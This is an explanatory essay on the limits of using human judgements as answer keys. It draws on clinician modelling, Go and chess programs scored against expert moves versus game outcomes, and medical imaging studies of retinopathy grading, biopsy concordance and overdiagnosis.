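Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, look for the score at which a developer should stop trying to match the reference answers more closely. They work mainly with medical images on which experts outline structures such as tumours or nerve cells. They define *Peak Ground Truth* as the point beyond which closer similarity to the reference answers no longer improves real-world performance. Their illustrative curve, which is not based on measurements, puts this point at a similarity of about 0.9.

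The earlier key with 10 errors in 100 X-rays has such a peak, at a score of 90.

Kofler and colleagues suggest two bounds for locating the peak in practice. The lower bound is how well different annotators agree, and the upper bound is how well one annotator agrees with their own earlier answers. Kofler and colleagues interpret a score above the upper bound as a sign that the system has begun to fit noise.

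Either bound can be wrong. Suppose the radiologist who wrote the key rereads the 100 X-rays and again makes 10 mistakes. If most of her mistakes are lapses of attention, she repeats perhaps one of them and agrees with herself on 82 X-rays. A perfect system would score 90, above this upper bound, and appear to be fitting noise. The upper bound reaches 90 only if she repeats at least half of her mistakes. Similarly, the model in Richie and colleagues' first experiment beat the annotators' agreement with themselves without seeing the test labels. The lower bound fails when colleagues share most of their errors, as with the two radiologists who agreed on 96. Kofler and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors push both bounds too high.

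### Can a system learn from people and become better than them?

A separate question is whether a system that learns only from human answers can be truly more accurate than the people who gave them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

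Goldberg modeled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 scales to that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it copied. When Goldberg built the models from one-seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate than the psychologists 79% of the time.

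The models outperformed the psychologists because they removed noise. A psychologist may rate the same questionnaire differently on a day when they are tired or bored. These fluctuations push some ratings up and others down, so they largely cancel when a model's 11 weights are fitted to hundreds of ratings. The resulting formula applies the psychologist's usual policy the same way every time.

A model that copies a psychologist also misses some of what the psychologist notices. Goldberg's equations split a psychologist's accuracy into a part that the model's weighted sum captures and a part that it misses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.77 with their own model, so the first part contributes 0.77 times the model's accuracy of 0.31, or about 0.24. The remaining 0.04 or so comes from real patterns in the questionnaire that the weighted sum left out. The model gains more from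 consistency than it loses by missing these patterns, but the net gain is only 0.03.

The diagnoses were themselves human judgements, which weakens the evidence. Goldberg labels only three of the seven patient groups "uncontaminated", which presumably means that the staff who made the diagnoses had not used the questionnaire. The typical model did better than the psychologists in two of these groups and worse in the largest. The average across the three, weighted by number of patients, favours the psychologists by about 0.02.

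An earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, avoids this problem because the experimenters set the right answers themselves. Their subjects learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour, with feedback on each answer. By the end, one subject's judgements correlated with the right answers at 0.84. A simple model of those judgements reached 0.89, even though it was too simple to represent the true rule.

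A system that learns from people can therefore outperform a typical teacher, but it is harder for it to avoid errors that its teachers share. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges hold "common misconceptions" about some of the information, a model of them will repeat the mistake. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the result correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical model. Modelling that average did not help (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A simple formula that adds three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracts two others reached 0.44. The questionnaire contained information that even the averaged ratings missed, and more ratings from the same psychologists would not have recovered much of it.

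## What did Go and chess show about human moves as the answer key?

Goldberg could test his models only against other people's diagnoses. A Go or chess program can learn from records of expert games and be scored on how often it picks the expert's move, which makes the experts' moves an answer key. But it can also face a stricter test by playing games, where the rules decide who wins. Few tasks outside games give a result so quickly.

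### Scoring a program on expert moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on 27.4 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server. They held back 2 million positions from other games as a test. For each position, the network gave a probability to every point on the board, and its prediction counted as correct if the human had played at the point with the highest probability. Huang, himself a strong player (6 dan), took the same test on a random sample of positions. The researchers also played each contestant against GnuGo, an older Go program.

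| | Human moves matched | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| Small 3-layer network | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Larger 3-layer network | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 12-layer network | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Huang | 52% (±5.8) | 100% |

Among the networks, agreement with human moves was a good guide to strength, as it usually is while systems are much weaker than people. Huang's score is more surprising because it means that in nearly half the positions, a strong human would not have played the move the key counts as correct. But the recorded move was usually one a good player would consider, since it was among the best network's ten most likely moves 94% of the time.

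The answer key also mixed players of very different strengths. KGS has more games by weaker players than by stronger ones, so a network that copied the record would mostly imitate weaker play. Maddison and colleagues therefore gave the network each player's rank as an input. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when set to play like a 1-dan player and 68% when set to play like a 9-dan.

### Training to win

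DeepMind, Google's London AI company, began its program AlphaGo in the same way. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's imitation network matched 57.0% of human moves, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

They then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted the copy to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, so training no longer rewarded it for matching a human's move. They describe this as moving the network towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The retrained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which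 an earlier imitation network had beaten only 11% of the time.

Human moves remained useful in one part of the full AlphaGo program, the search, which plays out possible continuations and uses a network to choose which moves to explore. The search worked better with the imitator's suggestions than with those of the stronger copy. The researchers guessed that this was because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while the copy concentrated on the one it rated best. A wrong suggestion does little harm because the search can look further and reject it.

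AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

### A program that never saw a human move

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and the move it then chooses is usually better than the network's first suggestion. The network trains to predict the game's winner and the moves the search chose. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. The first version played 4.9 million games in three days.

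For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on the human games from KGS. They tested it and two self-taught networks on a separate collection of professional games. They measured how often each network's top-ranked move was the one the professional played, and how well each network predicted the winner from a position.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
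|---|---|---|
| Trained on human moves | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days (larger network) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A leaderboard based on human moves would rank the human-trained network above the self-taught program. But when both used the same kind of search, the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train.

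The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of winning and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Always predicting a 50% chance would give an error of 0.25, and perfect prediction would give 0. The human-trained network's error is 0.043 lower than the 0.25 baseline, and the three-day self-taught network's is 0.073 lower. One sentence in the manuscript states that the human-trained network predicted results better, but this contradicts the manuscript's own figures.

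Both columns come from the same professional games, but they rank the networks in opposite orders. One column scores the networks against the players' moves, which are human judgements, and the other against the games' outcomes.

Differences in training may explain part of the gap in predicting winners. When training on human games, the researchers gave this task only a hundredth of its usual weight, to stop the network from memorising how particular games ended. In self-play, predicting the winner counted as much as choosing moves. The human-trained network had also learned from amateur games, whose results may be a poor guide to professional ones.

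Low agreement with humans is not a sign of strength either. The network that trained for 40 days matched more professional moves than the one that trained for three days.

### Match results and Elo ratings

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, played under the same conditions as that match. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first been trained on human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

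Players of Go and chess summarise such results with *Elo ratings*, which assign each player a number so that the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead raises the stronger player's chance to about 76%. A program estimates all the ratings together by finding the numbers that best fit the results of the games played. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and the version that beat Lee Sedol 3,739. The 327-point gap between the first two predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87% of their games, close to the 89% it won in the longer match.

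An Elo rating has no maximum, unlike a score against an answer key. A system that already beats every opponent can still gain rating points by beating a new, stronger one.

Ratings depend on who played whom, because predictions use only the differences between players' ratings. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has reached a rating above 3,900, and that a rating like 5,185 can be measured only in games against other programs, because humans lose every time. If the two figures are on the same scale, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against a program rated 5,185. DeepMind's researchers found that ratings based on their programs' games against one another were unrealistically high. To correct this, they included the results of two five-game matches, against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, which tie the scale to human players.

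The matches against humans provide very different amounts of evidence that the programs were better. A program exactly as good as Lee Sedol would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, so on its own the 4–1 result is weak evidence that AlphaGo was better. A program exactly as good as Fan Hui would win 5–0 about 3% of the time. Master's 60–0 record is much stronger evidence, because even a program that won 95% of its games against these professionals would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. These figures assume that the games are independent, which may not be quite true if the humans were still working out how to play against a machine.

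### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol startled the commentators. In a post after the match, Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, but a test that scored moves by whether an expert had played them would almost certainly have marked this one wrong.

Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. So the estimate measures how unusual a move is and does not separate brilliant moves from bad ones. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, similarly argued on Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but it is creative only if it also works.

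AlphaGo's win does not prove that move 37 was the best move available, because the result of a game depends on all of its well over a hundred moves. Judging a single move requires comparing the chances of winning after it with the chances after the alternatives.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program much stronger than any human to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The program simulated 10,000 continuations after each move, about 58 billion in all. Shin and colleagues also measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. A game that reached a new sequence at move 9 counted as more novel than one that did so at move 15.

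Professionals' moves improved after strong programs appeared, new sequences became more common, and novelty became more closely associated with quality. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies with related findings. In the first, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves had been fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong free program became available. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points above the old level in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. In the second, Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

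Using a program as the judge could somewhat inflate the measured improvement in human play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites work that replayed 300 years of human games and found a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. A professional who memorises a program's preferred openings will score well with that program, or with one that learned in the same way, even if those openings contain a mistake that the player and the programs share. This is the shared-error problem again, with an answer key written by a machine. It is less serious here because the program's wins show that its judgement is better than that of the people it grades.

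Expert moves from 2015 are an outdated answer key. A professional who has since adopted the programs' openings would probably match fewer of those moves than a 2015 professional would have, while playing better.

### Do experts err on half their moves?

In a blog post, the researcher Gavin Leech argued from DeepMind's figures that the best human Go players make suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on about half of their moves. Go has simple rules and gives quick, objective feedback, which makes it an excellent game for people to learn. He reasoned that experts in messier fields should therefore do worse than Go players, and so should also make suboptimal decisions at least half the time.

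The first problem is that several moves may be equally good. If every position had two equally good moves, and two perfect players each chose between them at random, they would agree only half the time, though neither made a mistake. Huang, a strong amateur, matched only 52% of the moves in his sample, which other people had played on KGS. If mismatches were errors, he and the KGS players would have to be wrong about each other's moves nearly as often as Leech thinks professionals are wrong.

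The argument also combines facts about two different players, the network alone and the full program with search. The network that matched 49% to 51% of professional moves chose its top-ranked move without any search. DeepMind rated the larger network alone at 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and the full program at 5,185. A professional who disagrees with the network alone may well be right. DeepMind's table does not give the share of professional moves that the full program would have played.

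A mismatch can also reflect different aims. One of Leech's readers pointed out that AlphaGo optimises only for its chance of winning, so it often plays a dull, safe move when it is ahead. A human might go for a larger lead or a more interesting game. Leech replied that the stakes in the famous matches were high enough to discourage players from doing this, which is fair, but most of the professional games in the test set were not from those matches. He also raised a "distinct big problem" with his argument, which is that it treats a game as a set of independent moves.

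Agreement rates cannot settle how often people err, because a program and a professional can agree on a wrong move. The true figure could therefore be higher than half. AlphaGo Zero's favourite corner sequences included some previously unknown to professionals, so humans did have something to learn. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* records that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. Shin and colleagues' approach is more informative because it measures how much each move reduces the player's chance of winning. A player can be very good even if most of their moves reduce that chance by a tiny amount.

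The case for generalizing from Go to other fields is even weaker. A Go player picks from about 250 legal moves, many of them nearly as good as the best. A radiologist deciding whether an X-ray is normal has only two options, one of them right, so being wrong half the time would be no better than flipping a coin.

### Exact answers in chess endings

In chess, too, matching human moves is different from playing well. Maia is a program built to predict what a human at a given skill level will play. According to *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), Maia's nine versions, each trained on games by players in a different rating range, match 46% to 52% of human moves, more than Stockfish and Leela, two engines that play far better than any person. Each version is most accurate for players near the level it was trained on, and accuracy starts to drop for players rated above 1900, the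 highest level in the training data. A test that used human moves as the answer key would rank a program imitating an ordinary club player above both engines.

Programs have worked out the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, assuming that both sides play perfectly. These *endgame tablebases* are an answer key without errors, so they are a better standard than human moves or strong engines.

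Before computers could analyse endgames exhaustively, human judgement was the only answer key, and it was sometimes wrong. For more than a century, chess players believed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops if the defender reached a particular set-up. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed every position in this endgame and showed that the bishops generally win. Winning can take more than 50 accurate moves, which may be why no player had found the method in a game. An examiner relying on the old manuals would have marked "the bishops win" as a mistake.

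Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to grade the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They counted a move as a mistake only when it changed the result that perfect play would give, such as by turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The engine did not have to find the quickest win. Under a key that accepted only the quickest win, many perfectly good moves would have counted as mistakes.

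In 4.7 million chess endings with one king and one pawn on each side, the network's first choice was a mistake in 20,884 positions, or about 0.4%. When the engine also searched 400 continuations before moving, the number fell to 423, or one in about 11,000. In one hard position, where two king moves win and a third only draws, the engine kept choosing the drawing move until it had searched about 12,000 continuations. A human examiner could not reliably judge errors this rare, but checking against the tablebase catches all of them.

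### Can a weaker judge rank stronger players?

No tablebase covers a chess middlegame, so grading moves there requires an engine, which may be weaker than the players. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, used an engine called Crafty to rank the world chess champions. For each position, they compared Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move with its evaluation of its top move, then averaged the difference over the champion's games. Crafty was rated below many of the champions, and critics objected that it was too weak to be used to rank them. In a follow-up, Guid, Bratko and a colleague concluded that a stronger engine would be unlikely to reverse the order of two champions whose scores clearly differed.

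As with noisy labels, the ranking is still correct if Crafty's mistakes hurt every champion about equally, but it goes wrong if they favour one champion, for instance because his style matches the moves Crafty tends to choose.

Even if Crafty ranks the champions accurately, it cannot show that any of them is better than Crafty, because its own preferred moves have zero loss by definition. The assessor's ranking has the same advantage in Soboroff's argument. Testing whether a champion is better would require a match between the champion and Crafty, or a stronger engine to check the moves on which they disagree.

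### What winning leaves open

A match shows only which player is better against the other, in the kinds of positions that came up. Elo ratings extend the result to opponents the player has never met by assuming that strength is a single quantity. On that assumption, a program that beats the best players should easily beat an amateur. But ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world’s Go champions now humans are making a comeback* reports that in February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with an unusual style of play that it handled badly.

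## What happens in medical imaging when expert readers supply the answers?

The result of a Go game is known within hours, but it may take years to find out whether a scan that looks normal really is. Many studies of imaging software therefore use experts' readings of the same images as the answer key.

Developers of software that reads medical images usually report its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). To calculate either, someone must first sort the cases into diseased and healthy. If a panel of readers does the sorting, the panel's mistakes affect both figures.

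### One thousand scans

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and a panel of radiologists finds 80 of them and raises no false alarms. The panel's readings become the answer key, which labels 80 scans as diseased and 920 as healthy.

A new system flags all 100 diseased scans and, like the panel, no healthy ones. Its measured sensitivity is 100% because it flags every scan that the panel flagged. But it also flags the 20 diseased scans that the panel missed, which the key counts as healthy. Those 20 are scored as false alarms, so its measured specificity is 97.8% (900 of 920). The table compares it with three other systems.

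| System | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Finds the panel's 80 and 10 of the 20 it missed | 100% | 98.9% | 90% | 100% |
| Finds all 100 | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Finds the panel's 80 and flags 20 healthy scans | 100% | 97.8% | 80% | 97.8% |

In the first three rows, measured specificity falls as the system gets better. The last two rows have the same measured figures, although one system never makes a mistake and the other misses a fifth of the disease and sends 20 healthy people for more tests. Somebody has to look again at the 20 disputed scans to tell the two systems apart.

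A developer who trusted the measured figures might adjust the perfect system to flag fewer patients until its "false alarms" disappeared. The system would then miss the same 20 patients that the panel missed.

### Eye photographs graded by majority vote

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of vision loss. Clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. A grader rates each photograph on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative), and patients rated moderate or worse need closer follow-up.

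Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network at Google on 128,175 retinal photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. They then tested it on two new sets of photographs. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded every photograph in these sets, and their majority vote decided which patients needed referral.

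In the larger test set, the majority referred 683 of 8,788 photographs. At a setting chosen for high specificity, the algorithm flagged 617 of those 683, a sensitivity of 90.3%, with a specificity of 98.1%. At a more sensitive setting, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity was 93.4%.

A specificity of 98.1% means that the algorithm flagged 150 photographs that the majority had not referred. Like the 20 disputed scans, some may have shown disease that the majority missed. The votes make this plausible. On the photographs that the majority referred, an average of 77.7% of the ophthalmologists agreed that referral was needed, and they were unanimous on only 19.6%. Since so many referrals were not unanimous, other cases probably fell just short of a majority.

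Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may do less well on subtle signs of disease that most ophthalmologists would not identify. Their test could not measure this because its answer key records photographs with such signs as healthy. They chose the test graders for their high self-consistency, but a grader can be consistently wrong. Because these graders had also helped to develop the algorithm, Gulshan and colleagues called for another test with a key from different people.

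In one experiment, researchers kept the algorithm and a set of development photographs the same and changed only the answer key. They set the algorithm to catch 97% of the cases marked as diseased in the key and measured its specificity. Specificity was 36% lower when the key used one grade per photograph than when it used all the available grades, an average of 4.5 per photograph. This is probably because a single grader sometimes marks a healthy eye as diseased. To catch 97% of the marked cases, the algorithm has to flag some of these eyes too, which requires a lower threshold that also flags many other healthy eyes.

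Using fewer grades per photograph in training made almost no difference. Random errors in training labels largely cancel over 100,000 photographs, but every error in the test answer key affects the score.

### Majority vote compared with discussion

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested the majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs. They then reviewed and discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade, a process called *adjudication*.

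In their first grades, individual specialists found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the photographs that the final consensus rated moderate or worse, with very few false alarms. A majority vote of those grades found 88.1%. Mild disease was harder to detect. The consensus rated 125 photographs as mild, and the majority vote had called 58 of them healthy.

The 1,000-scan exercise can be repeated with real data from the published counts. The consensus found mild or worse retinopathy in 335 photographs. The majority vote had found it in 255 of these and in 9 others. If the consensus is right, a system that made no mistakes would score 96.6% for sensitivity and 94.8% for specificity against the majority vote. Its 80 "false alarms" would all be cases that the majority had missed.

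The choice of key also changed how much Google's software seemed to have improved. Krause and colleagues graded three versions with both keys. They used the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen diseased photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These results are for moderate or worse disease:

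| Version of the software | AUC, majority vote as key | AUC, consensus as key |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| 2016 model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new model's lead over the 2016 model is 0.034 with the majority vote as the key and 0.044 with the consensus. The choice of key made a larger difference for mild or worse disease. Sharper images raised the software's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote.

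Sharper images help software detect microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are often the only sign of mild disease. One may cover a pixel or less in the small images the 2016 model used and about seven pixels in the larger ones. Human graders miss them too. Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists and found 193 photographs with different grades. A specialist who reviewed these attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms, so software that detected microaneurysms would often have been marked wrong when scored against the majority vote.

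The specialist attributed another 39 to artifacts, such as dust on the camera lens that looked like disease. Dust looks much the same to every grader, so graders can easily make the same mistake, which a vote does not correct. In a discussion, one specialist can point out to the others that the spot is dust.

Even so, if the consensus is correct, the majority vote ranked the three versions of the software in the right order, so someone who only wanted to choose the best one would not have needed the discussions.

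The consensus can also differ from the truth. The standard definitions did not settle every case, such as whether a photograph with many haemorrhages shows moderate or severe disease. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they went along, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. Their consensus was therefore partly a convention, and three other specialists might have settled on a different one. The specialists could also judge only what a flat photograph shows. Doctors generally need depth images to diagnose swelling at the centre of the retina, so Krause and colleagues had to infer it from fatty deposits nearby.

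### Accuracy or agreement?

Mermel accepts as a reference standard either a widely agreed gold standard or, where none exists, a proxy that is highly correlated with the clinical outcome. In Mermel's view, developers with neither can claim only agreement.

By that rule, a panel's vote would count as a reference standard only if there were evidence that the patients it calls diseased are much more likely to lose their sight than the patients it clears. Neither the panel's seniority nor its unanimity is such evidence. Without such evidence, Gulshan and colleagues' sensitivity of 97.5% should be reported as 97.5% agreement with the panel's positive readings, which is a weaker claim.

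### Biopsies also need a reader

A biopsy seems to be a firmer reference for cancer than an expert's reading of an image, but it also depends on human judgment. When a mammogram looks suspicious, a doctor can take a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine under a microscope and interpret. Doctors treat this biopsy as the gold standard.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, gave US pathologists sets of 60 breast biopsies and compared 6,900 of their diagnoses with those of a panel of three experts. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time overall, 96% of the time for invasive cancer, and 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Jensen (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance in breast biopsies*, notes that the pathologists gave a less serious diagnosis than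 the panel in 35% of the atypia cases, which leaves about 17% in which they gave a more serious one.

The three experts did not always agree with each other either. HealthDay's *Accuracy high for pathologists interpreting breast biopsy* (2015) reports that their independent diagnoses were unanimous on 75% of the biopsies. Three people agree less easily than two, so the experts were probably more consistent than the pathologists they were grading. But they still had to settle the remaining quarter of the answer key among themselves. The "accuracy" in the headline measures how often the pathologists agreed with the experts' diagnoses.

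Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* summarises earlier research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and 53% of atypia. For atypia, a pathologist agrees with their own earlier reading only slightly more often than with an expert panel. Much of the disagreement probably comes from individuals wavering over an unclear boundary, and less from pathologists holding different fixed views.

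Experts also find this boundary hard to judge. In a British and Irish exercise, *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert breast pathologists reread 10 biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree, and then discussed them in two online meetings. After their biopsies, all 10 patients had more tissue removed, which was benign, and their mammograms the next year were normal. These results are reassuring, but they can't show whether the first samples contained atypia, because atypia describes how cells look and often doesn't lead to cancer.

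### More consistent, but closer to the truth?

Software that diagnoses cancer learns from images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer", and developers judge it by how well it matches those labels. *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) argues that such software will therefore apply the pathologists' criteria more consistently than they do. But no independent standard shows where early cancer begins, so its diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" (quoted in Health Imaging).

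Their main worry is *overdiagnosis*, which means finding abnormalities that meet the pathological definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, explains that further investigation can show a false positive to be a mistake, whereas an overdiagnosed abnormality does meet the criteria for the disease. Rereading the slide more carefully would only confirm the diagnosis.

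Suppose that pathologists confirm cancer in all 100 diseased scans from the earlier example, but that 15 of these cancers would never have harmed anyone. A system that flags all 100 scores 100% for sensitivity. A system that could recognise the 15 harmless cancers and flag only the other 85 would score 85%, although it would spare 15 people unnecessary treatment. It would score lower even if the pathologists made no mistakes, because their labels record whether cancer is present rather than whether it will cause harm, which is what matters to patients.

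Adamson and Welch expect software to make overdiagnosis more common in two ways. It will find subtler abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies of ambiguous tissue. It will also be faster and cheaper than people, and Healthcare IT News quotes their view that "higher throughput" will only create more opportunities for overdiagnosis.

*Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, an opinion article published in the Miami Herald in early 2020, applied the argument to a well-known claim of superhuman performance. Researchers at Google Health and several medical centres had reported in *Nature* that their system identified breast cancer on mammograms better than radiologists did. The reference answers came from pathologists, who had examined biopsies taken after an abnormal mammogram.

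An answer key based on biopsies is fairer to the software than one written by a panel of radiologists, because a system that finds cancers radiologists miss can outscore them. But the comparison then depends on the pathologists' definition of cancer, and a system could beat radiologists partly by finding more cancers that would never have caused harm. Biopsies also cover only the abnormalities that someone thought worth sampling, so researchers need to follow up everyone else later to learn whether they had cancer.

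Adamson and Welch propose using the disagreement among pathologists instead of hiding it. A diverse panel would examine each biopsy, and the software would learn three categories: everyone says cancer, everyone says not cancer, and the panel disagrees. Riboldi (2020) explains in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that pathologists could then re-examine the uncertain cases, and oncologists might treat them more conservatively. Adamson and Welch also argue that a patient whose panel disagreed should be more optimistic than one whose panel was unanimous. That seems likely, but they give no figures in the article.

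### When consistency does bring software closer to the truth

Adamson and Welch separate consistency from truth too sharply. When readers' errors are random, a system that removes the randomness is also more often right. This is why Goldberg's models of psychologists were slightly more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Pathologists repeated 53% of their atypia diagnoses six months later, which suggests that a lot of randomness remains in their readings.

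The retinal software is better evidence, because Krause and colleagues tested it against a more careful reference than the labels it learned from. They trained the new model on about 1.7 million photographs with unadjudicated grades and chose its settings using only 3,737 others with consensus grades. On the test photographs, the model found 204 of the 210 cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse. The three specialists each found between 156 and 172 of them on their own, and their majority vote found 185.

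The model, however, raised 123 false alarms, compared with 10 for the majority vote. In 75 of these, the consensus had found mild disease, so the model had overrated the severity of disease that was present. Krause and colleagues had set the model to be very sensitive, and after comparing it with the specialists across different settings, they concluded that the two were about equally good. This result was not superhuman, but the model had learned mostly from ordinary grades, and it matched specialists on a stricter answer key despite the mistakes in those grades.

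If a network learns from many individual pathologists' labels, its output for a new slide tends towards the share of them who would say "cancer". An output of 0.6 marks the slide as one on which pathologists would disagree, which is most of what Adamson and Welch want from their third category. A hospital worried about overdiagnosis could order a biopsy or treatment only above a higher threshold. Developers often discard this information by converting the output to a yes or no and comparing it with a majority vote.

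None of this helps with errors that pathologists share. If nearly all of them call a harmless abnormality cancer, the software's output will be close to 1, and averaging over more pathologists will only reinforce the error. Adamson and Welch are therefore right about abnormalities that meet the definition of cancer without being dangerous, but too pessimistic about cases that pathologists find confusing. The share of each kind of case has to be measured for each task, and it may be quite different for moderate retinopathy than for early breast cancer.

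### What recent studies use, and what journals ask for

Expert reading is still the usual reference for retinopathy software. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models*, a 2026 review of 41 studies, found that the reference was expert interpretation using the five-step scale. In 33 of the studies, the researchers stated that experienced ophthalmologists had done the grading. The scale, which the review calls the "gold standard", only defines the categories, so a person still has to decide whether a red dot on a photograph is a microaneurysm or dust.

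*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, another 2026 study, used the readings of a single ophthalmologist as its reference standard. The ophthalmologist had more than 15 years' experience and read the same photographs as the software without seeing its answers. This is reasonable for triage, where a clinic mainly wants software to refer the same patients its consultant would. But the study could not show that the software was better than the ophthalmologist, because any disagreement between them counted as the software's error.

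In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published an AI version of STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the AI version puts new emphasis on where the data came from, how people annotated them, how the developers built the algorithm, and whether anyone evaluated it on outside data. The annotation item matters most here, because a reader who knows how many experts graded each image, and how they settled disagreements, can judge how far to trust a specificity of 97.8%.

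STARD-AI is a checklist of what researchers should disclose, so a study can follow it fully and still use one person's opinion as the truth. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* also warns that the checklist is long and will work only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. The first item of the general STARD 2015 checklist, which the EQUATOR Network publishes, is to identify the work as a study of diagnostic accuracy by naming a measure such as sensitivity or AUC. Under Mermel's rule, researchers should not use those terms unless their answer key is a reference standard.

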